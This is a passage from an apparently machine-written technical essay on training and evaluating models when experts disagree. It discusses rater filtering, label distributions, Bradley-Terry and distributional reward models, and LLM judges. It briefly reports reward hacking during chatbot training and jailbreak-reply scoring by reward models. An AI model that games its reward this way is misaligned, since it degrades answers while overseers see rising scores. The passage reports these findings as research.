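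The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful).

These raters never saw the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within each theme. They divided this by the variance expected if the same rater's scores had been grouped at random. They averaged the ratios for each rater, split the raters at the median, and simulated many panels of five from each half. A panel judged a request harmful if most of its members rated it above 50.

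The more consistent half were stricter, by 13.19 points on average, so some requests just below the line moved above it. With only these raters, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3 per cent) differed from the full group's. With only the *less* consistent raters, 11 labels differed. The paper doesn't explain how it reached its headline figure of 18.6 per cent, but 17 and 11 add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent of 150. If the headline figure combines them, it includes labels that changed when the researchers removed the consistent raters. The abstract also presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but this is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

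Some labels would also have changed after a random split, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. If 53 of 100 people rate a request above 50, a random half of the 100 will have the opposite majority about one time in five. Comparing the 17 changes with the number from random halves would show how much the screen itself contributed.

A larger concern is that the inconsistency ratio can penalise careful reading. Take two invented raters who each judge five requests on two themes.

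| | Ratings on first theme | Ratings on second theme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 85, 85, 90, 95, 95 | 15, 15, 20, 25, 25 | 0.02 |
| Second rater | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.1 |

The first rater judges almost entirely by topic. The second distinguishes harmless from dangerous requests on the same topic, as Li and colleagues intended when they generated requests at 11 levels of harm. But Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, so their screen would keep the first rater and remove the second. This could also help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, if some of them treated whole topics as off limits.

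The ratio also depended more on the theme than on the rater. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between raters explained about 11 per cent of the variance that remained after accounting for rater characteristics such as age and education, while differences between themes explained about half. The raters didn't divide into a reliable group and an unreliable one. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

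Real repeats, which the paper also recommends, are a fairer test, but they too can exclude thoughtful raters. Suppose a clinician finds a reply so borderline that she would accept it three times out of four. Even if she considers it carefully each time, her chance of giving the same verdict twice is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. A colleague who applies a crude rule will look more reliable. The test is also imprecise, because Ghafouri and colleagues suggest only 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20, a measured consistency rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

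A company could reduce this risk by setting a pass mark for consistency only on repeated questions with settled answers, where a careful expert should rarely change her answer. If several clinicians reverse themselves on the same contested reply, the reply is probably a close call, and their changes are useful information about it. If one clinician also keeps reversing herself on settled questions such as drug doses, the company has good reason to stop using her ratings.

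## Training on disagreement instead of a single label

After checking for errors and deciding whose ratings to keep, the developer has to choose what the model will learn from an item the experts disagree on. The options below start with the one that keeps the least of their judgments.

| Option | Target for a reply that three clinicians accept and two reject | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Accept" | The votes |
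| Label distribution | 60 per cent accept, 40 per cent reject | Several votes per item |
| One example per rater | "Accept" three times, "reject" twice | The same votes, stored separately |
| One output per rater or school | Each clinician's own verdict | Rater identifiers, and many items per rater |
| Distribution of rewards | A range of scores | Comparisons, and preferably ratings on a fixed scale |
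| Written answer | An explanation of the split | The experts' reasons |

### Labels, shares and separate votes

With a majority label, the loss for the reply to the distressed user is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to acceptance. The loss would be the same if all five clinicians had accepted the reply. Ignoring disagreement in this way is wrong for a contested item, though it is fine for a drug dose.

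A developer can keep the majority label but give close votes less weight. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, multiply each item's loss by

$$\left|\ln\frac{n_{\text{yes}}+1}{n_{\text{no}}+1}\right|.$$

A 5–0 vote gets a weight of ln 6, or 1.79, and a 3–2 vote gets ln(4/3), or 0.29, so the unanimous item counts about six times as much. This weighting and several related methods gave inconsistent benefits when tested on text, images and health records.

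A label distribution uses the shares themselves as the target. The loss is the cross-entropy,

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \ln q_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of experts who chose answer *c* and $q_c$ is the model's probability for it. For the clinicians' reply, even the best prediction, 60 per cent acceptance, has a loss of 0.67, because no prediction can match all five verdicts.

Giving the model one example per rater has almost the same effect. The three "accept" losses and two "reject" losses add up to five times the cross-entropy, so the best prediction is still 60 per cent. But a reply with ten raters will count twice as much as one with five unless the developer corrects for it. Kang and Mussmann cite a large 2025 comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues, in which these two simple methods outperformed more complex ones.

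### What classifiers learn from the shares

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared label distributions with majority labels on three datasets. ChaosNLI contains judgments of whether one statement follows from another, POPQUORN contains ratings of how polite a text is, and the third contains photographs that people find hard to classify. The researchers used existing models to turn each item into a list of numbers and trained only a small network on those numbers. They ran each version ten times.

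| Dataset | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, shares | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Hard photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares of raters who chose each label, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The abstract reports an average reduction of 32 per cent, but the published figures imply reductions of 13, 16 and 32 per cent, which average about 20 per cent.

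Only the models trained on shares were trained to minimise KL divergence, which is their cross-entropy loss minus a constant, so some reduction is unsurprising. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. It rose clearly on one dataset and didn't change detectably on the other two, so the models got better at predicting the disagreement without getting worse at predicting the majority. They still predicted disagreement poorly on ChaosNLI, where the correlation between the raters' uncertainty and the model's rose from 0.13 to only 0.28.

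An accuracy gain can also come from corrected labels, because researchers fix some wrong labels when they collect new votes to obtain the shares. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from that of training on the shares. They recruited 480 people to look at images of digits, about six people per image, and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Some images were ordinary handwriting, and others were blends of two digits that one model had generated and another had labelled.

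The new votes changed the majority label on about 3 per cent of the handwritten digits and 33 per cent of the blends. The researchers then trained small networks on the old labels, the new majority labels, or the new vote shares. These are the accuracies of one network, LeNet, measured against the new majority labels.

| Test images | Old labels | New majority labels | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|
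| Handwritten, raters split | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Blended, raters split | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| Blended, raters unanimous | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% |

Correcting labels produced most of the gain on the unanimous blends, while the shares produced all of it on the handwritten digits on which the raters disagreed. Comparing the old labels directly with the new shares would have attributed the gain from corrected labels to the shares as well.

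Pavlovic and colleagues also found that the model-generated labels were a poor substitute for human ones. Training on the human shares made one network less confident where people were unsure, with a correlation of −0.72, compared with −0.10 for the generated labels. This is only weak evidence against simulating a panel's disagreement with a language model, because the generated labels came from an unrelated technique for blending digits.

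Both studies used small networks trained on the judgments of ordinary people, and every task had a short list of possible answers. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the results would hold for language or medical images.

### One output for each rater or school

If the developer has stored rater identifiers, it can train a model to predict each rater's verdict. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, writes the prediction as $p(y_{ij}\mid h_i,e_j)$, where $h_i$ is a list of numbers representing item *i* and $e_j$ is another representing rater *j*. The usual loss is

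$$-\sum_{(i,j)} \ln p(y_{ij}\mid h_i,e_j),$$

added up over every judgment in the data. One such method, Jury Learning, predicts individual votes and lets the developer choose the jury. A developer could ask how a panel of four strict clinicians and one lenient one would vote, without hiring them.

The method needs many judgments from each rater, and it learns a rater's consistent mistakes as readily as their standards. Grouping raters by school gives each output more data but treats raters within a school as interchangeable.

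Rater identifiers can also serve the opposite purpose, discounting unusual votes. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each rater is, much as Dawid and Skene did, and trains the chatbot accordingly. On preferences from 227 people, this raised one model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent, and another's from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent. But an automatic judge does the scoring, and a higher win rate would not show whether the chatbot had lost a defensible minority view.

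### What a reward model learns from a 60–40 split

Most reward models learn from preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two replies' rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If 60 per cent of experts prefer A and the developer trains on their individual votes, the best fit is *P* = 0.6. The gap between the rewards is then 0.41, the same as for a reply that 60 per cent accept.

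In one hypothetical profession, 60 per cent of experts are certain that A is better, and 40 per cent are certain that B is. In another, every expert finds the choice close and would pick A six times out of ten. If 1,000 experts from either profession each vote once, A will get about 600 votes. The loss depends only on A's share of the votes, so the gap is 0.41 in both professions.

The developer would want to treat the two cases differently. Where everyone is unsure, either reply will probably do, but where two schools are certain, the developer has to choose a side or tell users about the dispute. Asking each expert again would distinguish the cases, because all the certain experts would repeat their votes, while only 52 per cent of the unsure ones would (0.6² + 0.4²). A single reward can't record this difference.

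Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observed this effect in trained reward models. Models trained on vote shares gave smaller gaps than models trained on majority labels, so disagreement appeared only as a weaker preference.

A weak preference can still produce a very one-sided chatbot. Developers commonly train the chatbot to maximise its reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model. The best solution gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the reply's reward. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the experts' 60–40 preference for A becomes a ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot chooses A over B about 98 per cent of the time. It would reproduce the 60–40 split only if β were 1.

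### How the other replies affect the ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when something affects the raters' choices but never reaches the reward model. They call this hidden context, and it includes a rater's school of thought, her reading of the instructions and her momentary slips. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply wins against the others:

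$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_b P(a \succ b),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any reply any score, so real reward models will follow the rule only approximately.

A reply can win the Borda count even if most experts prefer another reply to it. Suppose 60 per cent of clinicians are lenient and 40 per cent are strict.

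| Reply | Lenient clinicians' ranking | Strict clinicians' ranking | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crisis line, no question about suicide | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| B: crisis line and question | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| C: question, no crisis line | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

Clinicians prefer reply A to reply B by 60 to 40, but they unanimously prefer B to reply C, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives B the highest reward. B's reward is about 0.3 above A's, which implies that 58 per cent of clinicians prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. If the developer removes C from the data, A moves back ahead by 0.41, although the votes between A and B have not changed.

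B is arguably a sensible compromise, but the developer didn't choose it for that reason, and a different third reply could have changed the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the lenient clinicians falsely ranked B last, it would win only 40 per cent of its comparisons, and their favourite would come first.

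### How strongly experts care

Votes also don't record how strong each expert's preference is. Suppose 60 per cent of experts consider A better by 1 unit, and 40 per cent consider B better by 3. The votes favour A, with the usual gap of 0.41, but the average value favours B, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 is −0.6. If the minority preferred B by only 1 unit, the average would favour A by 0.2, but the votes would be the same.

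For this reason, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

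The two rankings agree when hidden context scatters raters' opinions in the same way for every reply, because preference learning then orders the replies by average value. They can differ when some replies divide people much more than others, as happens with contested items.

A developer could ask experts to rate how much better one reply is than another. But one clinician's 3 may mean the same as another's 1, and anyone can gain influence by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging the ratings is therefore not necessarily fairer than counting votes, though the developer can at least see which method it is using.

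### Reward models that predict a range

The alternative proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues is a reward model that gives each reply a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

$$-\ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can put one peak at 2 and another at 5.

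They tested both on a mixture of preferences. Raters chose the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half, but the reward models weren't told which was which. The researchers measured the share of variation in scores that the replies could explain. For the first version, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the mixture, which showed that the models were missing information that affected the raters' choices.

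The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1 per cent of pairs. The version with several fixed scores did so in 32.1 per cent of pairs when they used its average score, and in 13.4 per cent when they scored each reply near the bottom of its predicted range. With this second method, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

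This shows that a predicted range can reveal conflicting instructions, but the researchers tested reward models and didn't train a chatbot. A developer can't tell from a wide range whether experts belong to different schools or are individually unsure, since both count as hidden context. The formula also treats the scores for A and B as independent, although one strict clinician would judge both by the same standard.

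Another problem with the version that uses a mean and standard deviation is that comparisons alone can't determine its overall scale, as Fang and colleagues proved. A 60–40 split requires the fraction inside Φ to be about 0.25, which could be a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Their solution adds two thresholds, such as "safe to send" and "excellent", and records whether each reply passes them.

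Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of experts say a reply passes the lower threshold and 16 per cent say it passes the higher one, the fitted normal distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the figures for another reply are 60 and 40 per cent, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 2, so the experts' views of that reply are about four times as spread out.

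In their experiments, however, the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from language models. On preferences from the MultiPref dataset, the best threshold model chose the better reply on 82.1 per cent of RewardBench's pairs. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 71.7 per cent with vote shares and 75.9 per cent with majority labels. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the vote-share model scored 59.3 per cent and one of the threshold models scored 58.2 per cent. The ordinary models had no threshold labels, so some of the improvement on RewardBench may come from those labels rather than from modelling the spread.

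Vote shares looked better in the next stage, when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a small chatbot. The chatbot trained with majority labels quickly got worse, as did the one trained with a mean and standard deviation but no thresholds. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without writing better answers. They don't report the same rapid decline for vote shares. A separate reward model measured the quality of the answers, so people may not have noticed the same difference.

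A single mean and standard deviation also can't describe raters who split into two camps, because a normal distribution has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings often form separate clusters. Its reward model can predict distributions with several peaks, and it did so more often for replies on which human raters disagreed more.

### Masking answers that divide automatic judges

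Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead withhold training where judges disagree. Their judges are language models, so their results concern disagreement between models, not experts.

They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and two automatic judges scored each answer. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers measured disagreement about an answer as

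$$d = \frac{\text{highest rating}-\text{lowest rating}}{L-1},$$

where *L* is the top of the rating scale. On a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 2 give 0.5. If *d* exceeded a threshold, usually 0.30, they replaced the answer's reward with the average for the unmasked answers in its group, so the answer had no direct effect on training.

The strongest version also gave more weight to the more confident judge. A judge's confidence was 1/(1 + *v*), where *v* was the variance of the probabilities it gave to the five ratings. A judge that put all its probability on 4 had a confidence of 1, while one that split it evenly between 2 and 4 had a confidence of 0.5.

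| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.257 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, with masking | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, with masking | 0.364 |

A different grader also ranked the last version first. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that version scored 0.412, against 0.406 for the best single judge, but the difference was not significant.

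The benefit of masking depended on its threshold. In a test with 1,000 medical prompts, the score was 0.314 without masking. A threshold of 0.30 masked about 5 per cent of answers, and the score was 0.330. A threshold of 0.35 masked about 2 per cent, and the score was 0.273. Such a large drop from a small change in threshold suggests that chance differences between training runs may matter. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, masking added only 0.3 percentage points.

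The judges also weren't expressing two defensible views. In a later set of runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.61 per cent of the masked answers. In one case, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer said the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. DeepSeek's low rating was correct under the rubric, yet the mask removed the answer from training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that masking may also discard evidence of a safety problem that only one judge has noticed.

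A developer who applied the same mask to experts would be deleting contested items under another name.

### Written answers that state the split

A classifier outputs probabilities, so it can report a 60–40 split directly, but a chatbot answers in text. Suppose the developer trains a chatbot on one written answer per expert, with 60 answers following one school and 40 the other. A chatbot that imitated the experts perfectly would give each user one school's advice with full confidence. It would pick the school at random, so about 60% of users would get the first school's advice and the rest would get the second's, and none of them would learn of the split.

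An answer that describes the disagreement avoids this. The developer trains on it with the usual loss for written text,

$$-\sum_t \ln p(w_t\mid x, w_{<t}),$$

where *x* is the question, $w_t$ is the next word or piece of a word, and $w_{<t}$ is everything before it. For a trainee who asks whether a chatbot should ask distressed users about suicide, the answer might explain that some clinicians always want the question, while others object that the chatbot can't act on the reply. The experts' written reasons supply the content, and someone from each school should check that the answer represents them fairly.

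Such answers keep the most information, but they also need the most care. A chatbot may learn to say "experts disagree" out of habit, even when they don't. It may also invent percentages. The distressed user needs help rather than a survey of professional opinion, so the developer still has to decide what the chatbot will do for her.

The evidence for training on label distributions is strongest for classifiers and more mixed for reward models. None of the studies above tested the most relevant case, which is training a chatbot on a professional panel's recorded disagreements and then having professionals from each side judge its answers.

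### Objections to keeping the split

A deployed model must choose one action, but the best action may depend on what share of experts would accept it. This is one reason to keep the distribution of expert judgements. Suppose sending a reply that an expert would accept scores 1, sending one the expert would reject scores −3, and sending nothing scores 0. The chatbot should then send a reply only if at least 75 per cent of experts would accept it. A model trained on shares can separate a reply with 60 per cent support from one with 95 per cent, while majority labels tend to hide this difference. The developer can also change the scores without retraining the model that predicts the shares.

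The objection that label distributions include experts' errors is harder to answer. If 5 per cent of clinicians reject a good reply by mistake, the distribution teaches the model that 5 per cent of experts object to it. Random mistakes at this rate mostly make the model less confident, but shared mistakes can mislead it about what the profession thinks. The second round of review can remove some errors before training, and where a question has a known answer, the developer should use that answer.

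If 60 per cent of a profession would accept an answer, the share who accept it in a random panel of five has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. This noise has no consistent direction, so it averages out if the model sees many similar items. Majority labels, however, consistently overstate the more common view. Across many such items, the majority would be "accept" 68 per cent of the time with panels of five and 85 per cent of the time with panels of 25, so paying for more raters but keeping only the majority label would move the data further from the true 60 per cent.

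Studies by Singh and colleagues and by Pavlovic and colleagues support this reply, since both found benefits with six or seven raters per item. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* also got good results from about six people by asking how sure they were. But a specialised dataset may contain only 1,000 items, few of them alike, so the model has much less to average over.

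Minority views may also be harmful. A developer can record that 5 per cent of doctors hold a view without making a chatbot repeat it, and can exclude any view that fails peer review. The greater risk comes from rules that give minorities extra weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored replies at the lowest 1 per cent of the predicted range, which worked well against jailbreaks. If 5 per cent of a panel opposed a standard vaccine, the same rule could give a low score to every reply that recommended it.

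## Testing models and automatic judges against a divided panel

After training the chatbot, the developer has to test whether the training worked. Experts can judge the new replies, but they are slow and expensive, so the developer will probably use an automatic judge for most of the work and compare a sample of its verdicts with the experts'. The usual measure is accuracy against the panel's majority verdict. This works well on settled items, where nearly all competent experts agree, but on contested items it rewards a judge for ignoring the minority.

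### How a judge can outscore the experts

Suppose 60 per cent of clinicians accept a reply and 40 per cent reject it. A judge that always gives the majority answer will match a randomly chosen clinician 60 per cent of the time, while two randomly chosen clinicians will match each other only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The developer could announce that the judge agrees with experts more than experts agree with one another, although its answers show only which view is more popular. A judge that accepted such replies 60 per cent of the time would reproduce the profession's split exactly, but it would match a randomly chosen clinician only 52 per cent of the time and so look worse.

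If a share *p* of experts prefers the more popular answer, the majority-copying judge has an advantage of

$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (1-p)(2p-1).$$

The judge's advantage is largest on a 75–25 split, where it agrees with an expert 75 per cent of the time and two experts agree with each other 62.5 per cent of the time. The advantage disappears when the experts are unanimous or evenly divided.

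*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which tests a system that proposes research ideas, reports a real comparison with this pattern. Two language models acting as judges gave exactly the same preference as a person in 63.7 and 65.0 per cent of comparisons, while people matched one another in 44.0 per cent. But the two sides had directly opposed preferences in 10 per cent of comparisons or less in every pairing, so most mismatches involved one side calling a tie. The gap may therefore reflect how readily people and models declare ties. The sample was also small, so the 95 per cent interval for the human figure runs from 30 to 58 per cent.

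### Scoring the judge's probability

The developer can avoid rewarding majority-copying by asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict, or by running it many times and counting how often it accepts. It then compares the judge's probabilities *q* with the experts' shares *p*. One measure is the cross-entropy $H(p,q)$, the loss used to train on label distributions. Another is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which subtracts the lowest cross-entropy that any forecast could achieve:

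$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c} = H(p,q) - H(p,p).$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what an expert actually says, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". If *p* and *q* now stand for the share and the forecast of acceptance alone, its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right comes from the experts' disagreement, which no judge can reduce, and the second comes from the judge's error. Some authors add up the squared differences for both answers, which doubles every figure. Lower is better on all three measures.

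| Forecast of acceptance, when 60% accept | Right about the majority? | Brier score | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 100% | Yes | 0.40 | Infinite | Infinite |

Accuracy gives the last three forecasts the same score. It also marks the 40 per cent forecast wrong, though that forecast is closer to the truth than the 90 per cent one. The logarithmic measures have no upper limit on the penalty for false certainty, so one forecast of 100 per cent can ruin a judge's average. The Brier score is therefore easier to use with judges that often give forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent.

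A low Brier score can also come from easy items. On an item that 95 per cent of experts accept, a perfect forecast scores 0.05, compared with 0.24 on the 60–40 item. Scores are therefore comparable only between judges tested on the same items.

Comparing the forecast with a small panel's share also adds the panel's sampling noise to the measured error. On a 60–40 item, even a perfect forecast will have an average squared distance of 0.24/5, or 0.048, from the share in a panel of five. The developer can correct for this by subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ from each item's squared distance, where $\hat p$ is the panel's share and *n* is its size. The correction is noisy for one item but right on average. Scoring the forecast against each expert's verdict separately, as the Brier score does, needs no correction.

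### Leaving out one expert at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a judge can replace a person. The test leaves out each expert in turn and checks whether the judge or the missing expert better represents the others. After an allowance for the judge's lower cost, the test supports using the judge if it does better than at least half of the experts.

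The comparison is fair in that the judge and the expert left out are measured against the same people, but a judge can still do well by copying the majority. Suppose five clinicians always split three to two in the same way, and the judge always sides with the three. When the developer leaves out one of the three, the other four are split evenly, so the judge and the clinician left out each match two of them. When the developer leaves out one of the two, the judge matches three of the remaining four and the clinician matches one. The judge never does worse than the clinician left out, and with the allowance for cost, its ties could also count as wins.

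This test requires the same experts to judge every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human judgments of each item, replaces one of them with the automatic judge's, and checks whether agreement in the mixed panel is at least about as high as in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough.

On the 60–40 item, though, replacing one of three clinicians with a judge that copies the majority raises average pairwise agreement from 52 to about 57 per cent. The two remaining clinicians still agree with each other 52 per cent of the time, but each agrees with the judge 60 per cent of the time. A test that flags only a fall in agreement will pass this judge. A rise is good on settled items, where it probably means the judge makes fewer slips than people do, but on contested items the developer should check whether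 the judge has left out the minority view.

### Partial credit for minority answers

Medical educators have a similar problem when they examine students on questions that divide doctors. In a script concordance test, the candidate reads a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The candidate then says how far the information strengthens or weakens the case for that option, on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experts has already answered the same questions, and each answer earns

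$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{number of experts who chose it}}{\text{number who chose the most common answer}}.$$

*Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* gives an example in which six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. These answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points respectively, whereas majority scoring would give them 1, 0 and 0.

The partial credit is an improvement, but the most common answer still scores highest. A judge that always chose it would score 100 per cent, while an average member of the panel would score 77 per cent on this question (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17). The formula also gives the most common answer full credit whether ten experts chose it or only four, so it cannot show whether a model can estimate how divided the experts are.

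A candidate can raise their score by avoiding the ends of the scale if panels usually prefer moderate answers. Suppose three experts choose +2, five choose +1 and two choose 0. A candidate who believes the answer is +2 scores 0.6 for choosing it, but would score 1 for choosing +1. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports a proposal by Lineberry and colleagues to use only three points, because people misunderstand the five-point scale. That change would also remove the advantage in this example, since +1 and +2 would become one answer.

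Blind guessing does much worse. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, calculated that a random guesser would have scored about two standard deviations below the average of actual test-takers on three published tests. Avoiding extremes could still work, because it is a more informed strategy than guessing.

This answer key, like any based on a panel's votes, includes the panel's mistakes. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used 13 geriatricians' answers as its key, notes that scores measure agreement with combined expert opinion, not with an external standard.

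Researchers who assess language models have started to draw on this method. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which covers the reasoning that models write out, cites the method's construction guidelines and a review of its validity. A developer that scores a model this way should also publish how often the model and the panel chose each point on the scale, which would reveal a model that never gives a firm answer. The developer should state its scoring formula too, because the available formulas reflect different ideas of what the test measures, as Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) observe in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*.

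### Comparing the judge with an average

A judge can also look better than people because it is compared with their average rating, which is an easier comparison than matching one person with another. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked 16 managers to rate a language model's decisions in ten business scenarios. Each manager gave 40 ratings, scoring every decision from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The average correlation between two managers was 0.158. The automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average.

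The researchers conclude that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than experts follow one another. But averaging 16 people removes much of their individual noise, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, so the judge had a steadier target. If every pair of managers has a correlation of *r*, one manager's correlation with the average of *k* others is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

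With *r* = 0.158 and *k* = 15, this is 0.34. By the same reasoning, the judge's average correlation with a single manager would be about 0.33. In either like-for-like comparison, the judge's correlation is about twice a manager's, while the published figures suggest a ratio of more than four.

Even the better figure measures only agreement on the order of the ratings. The judge's average rating was 3.53 and the managers' was 4.58, and the judge came within one point of the managers' average on only 57.5 per cent of ratings. A developer could use this judge to pick the better of two decisions, but with a pass mark of 4 it would fail many decisions that the managers liked. The managers' ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale, which may be one reason they correlated so weakly with one another.

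A fair comparison can even reverse the ranking of models and people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three people and five language models judged answers to questions about culture. On one criterion, task quality, the models seemed to beat the people when the researchers compared the models with the three-person average and the people with one another. When they instead left one person out and compared both that person and a model with the other two people, the person was closer to them. Agreement between models and people was 88 per cent as high as agreement between people on this criterion, but only 58 and 66 per cent as high on two more subjective ones.

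### Judges that agree with one another

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that agreement between two automatic judges should not reassure a developer who lacks enough experts. The researchers recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and showed them pairs of literature reviews on topics they knew, without saying who or what had written each one. The experts compared the reviews on five criteria, choosing the better one, calling a tie or rejecting both. The researchers then gave 500 of these comparisons to a Qwen model and measured its agreement with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.

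| Criterion | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

The judges agreed with each other far more than one would expect from either the table's first column or chance if their mistakes were independent. On overall usefulness, the experts largely agreed with one another, so the subjectivity of the question cannot explain the judge's poor match with them. On research suggestions, the judge matched experts more often than experts matched one another. That does not make it better than an expert, partly because it received half a point whenever the expert saw no difference between the reviews.

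In the published rankings, the judge erred mainly on the human-written reviews. The experts placed these first, preferring them in 77 per cent of decisive comparisons with AI systems on overall usefulness, but the judge placed them eighth out of ten. It put the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with a rank correlation of about 0.97 by the ratings in the paper. A developer could therefore have used this judge to compare AI systems with each other, but would have been badly misled about how they compare with people.

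Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by showing it similar past comparisons and research gaps that experts had identified. The reported correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings for overall usefulness rose from 0.467 to 0.792. With only ten entries to rank, moving the human reviews up several places could account for much of that rise.

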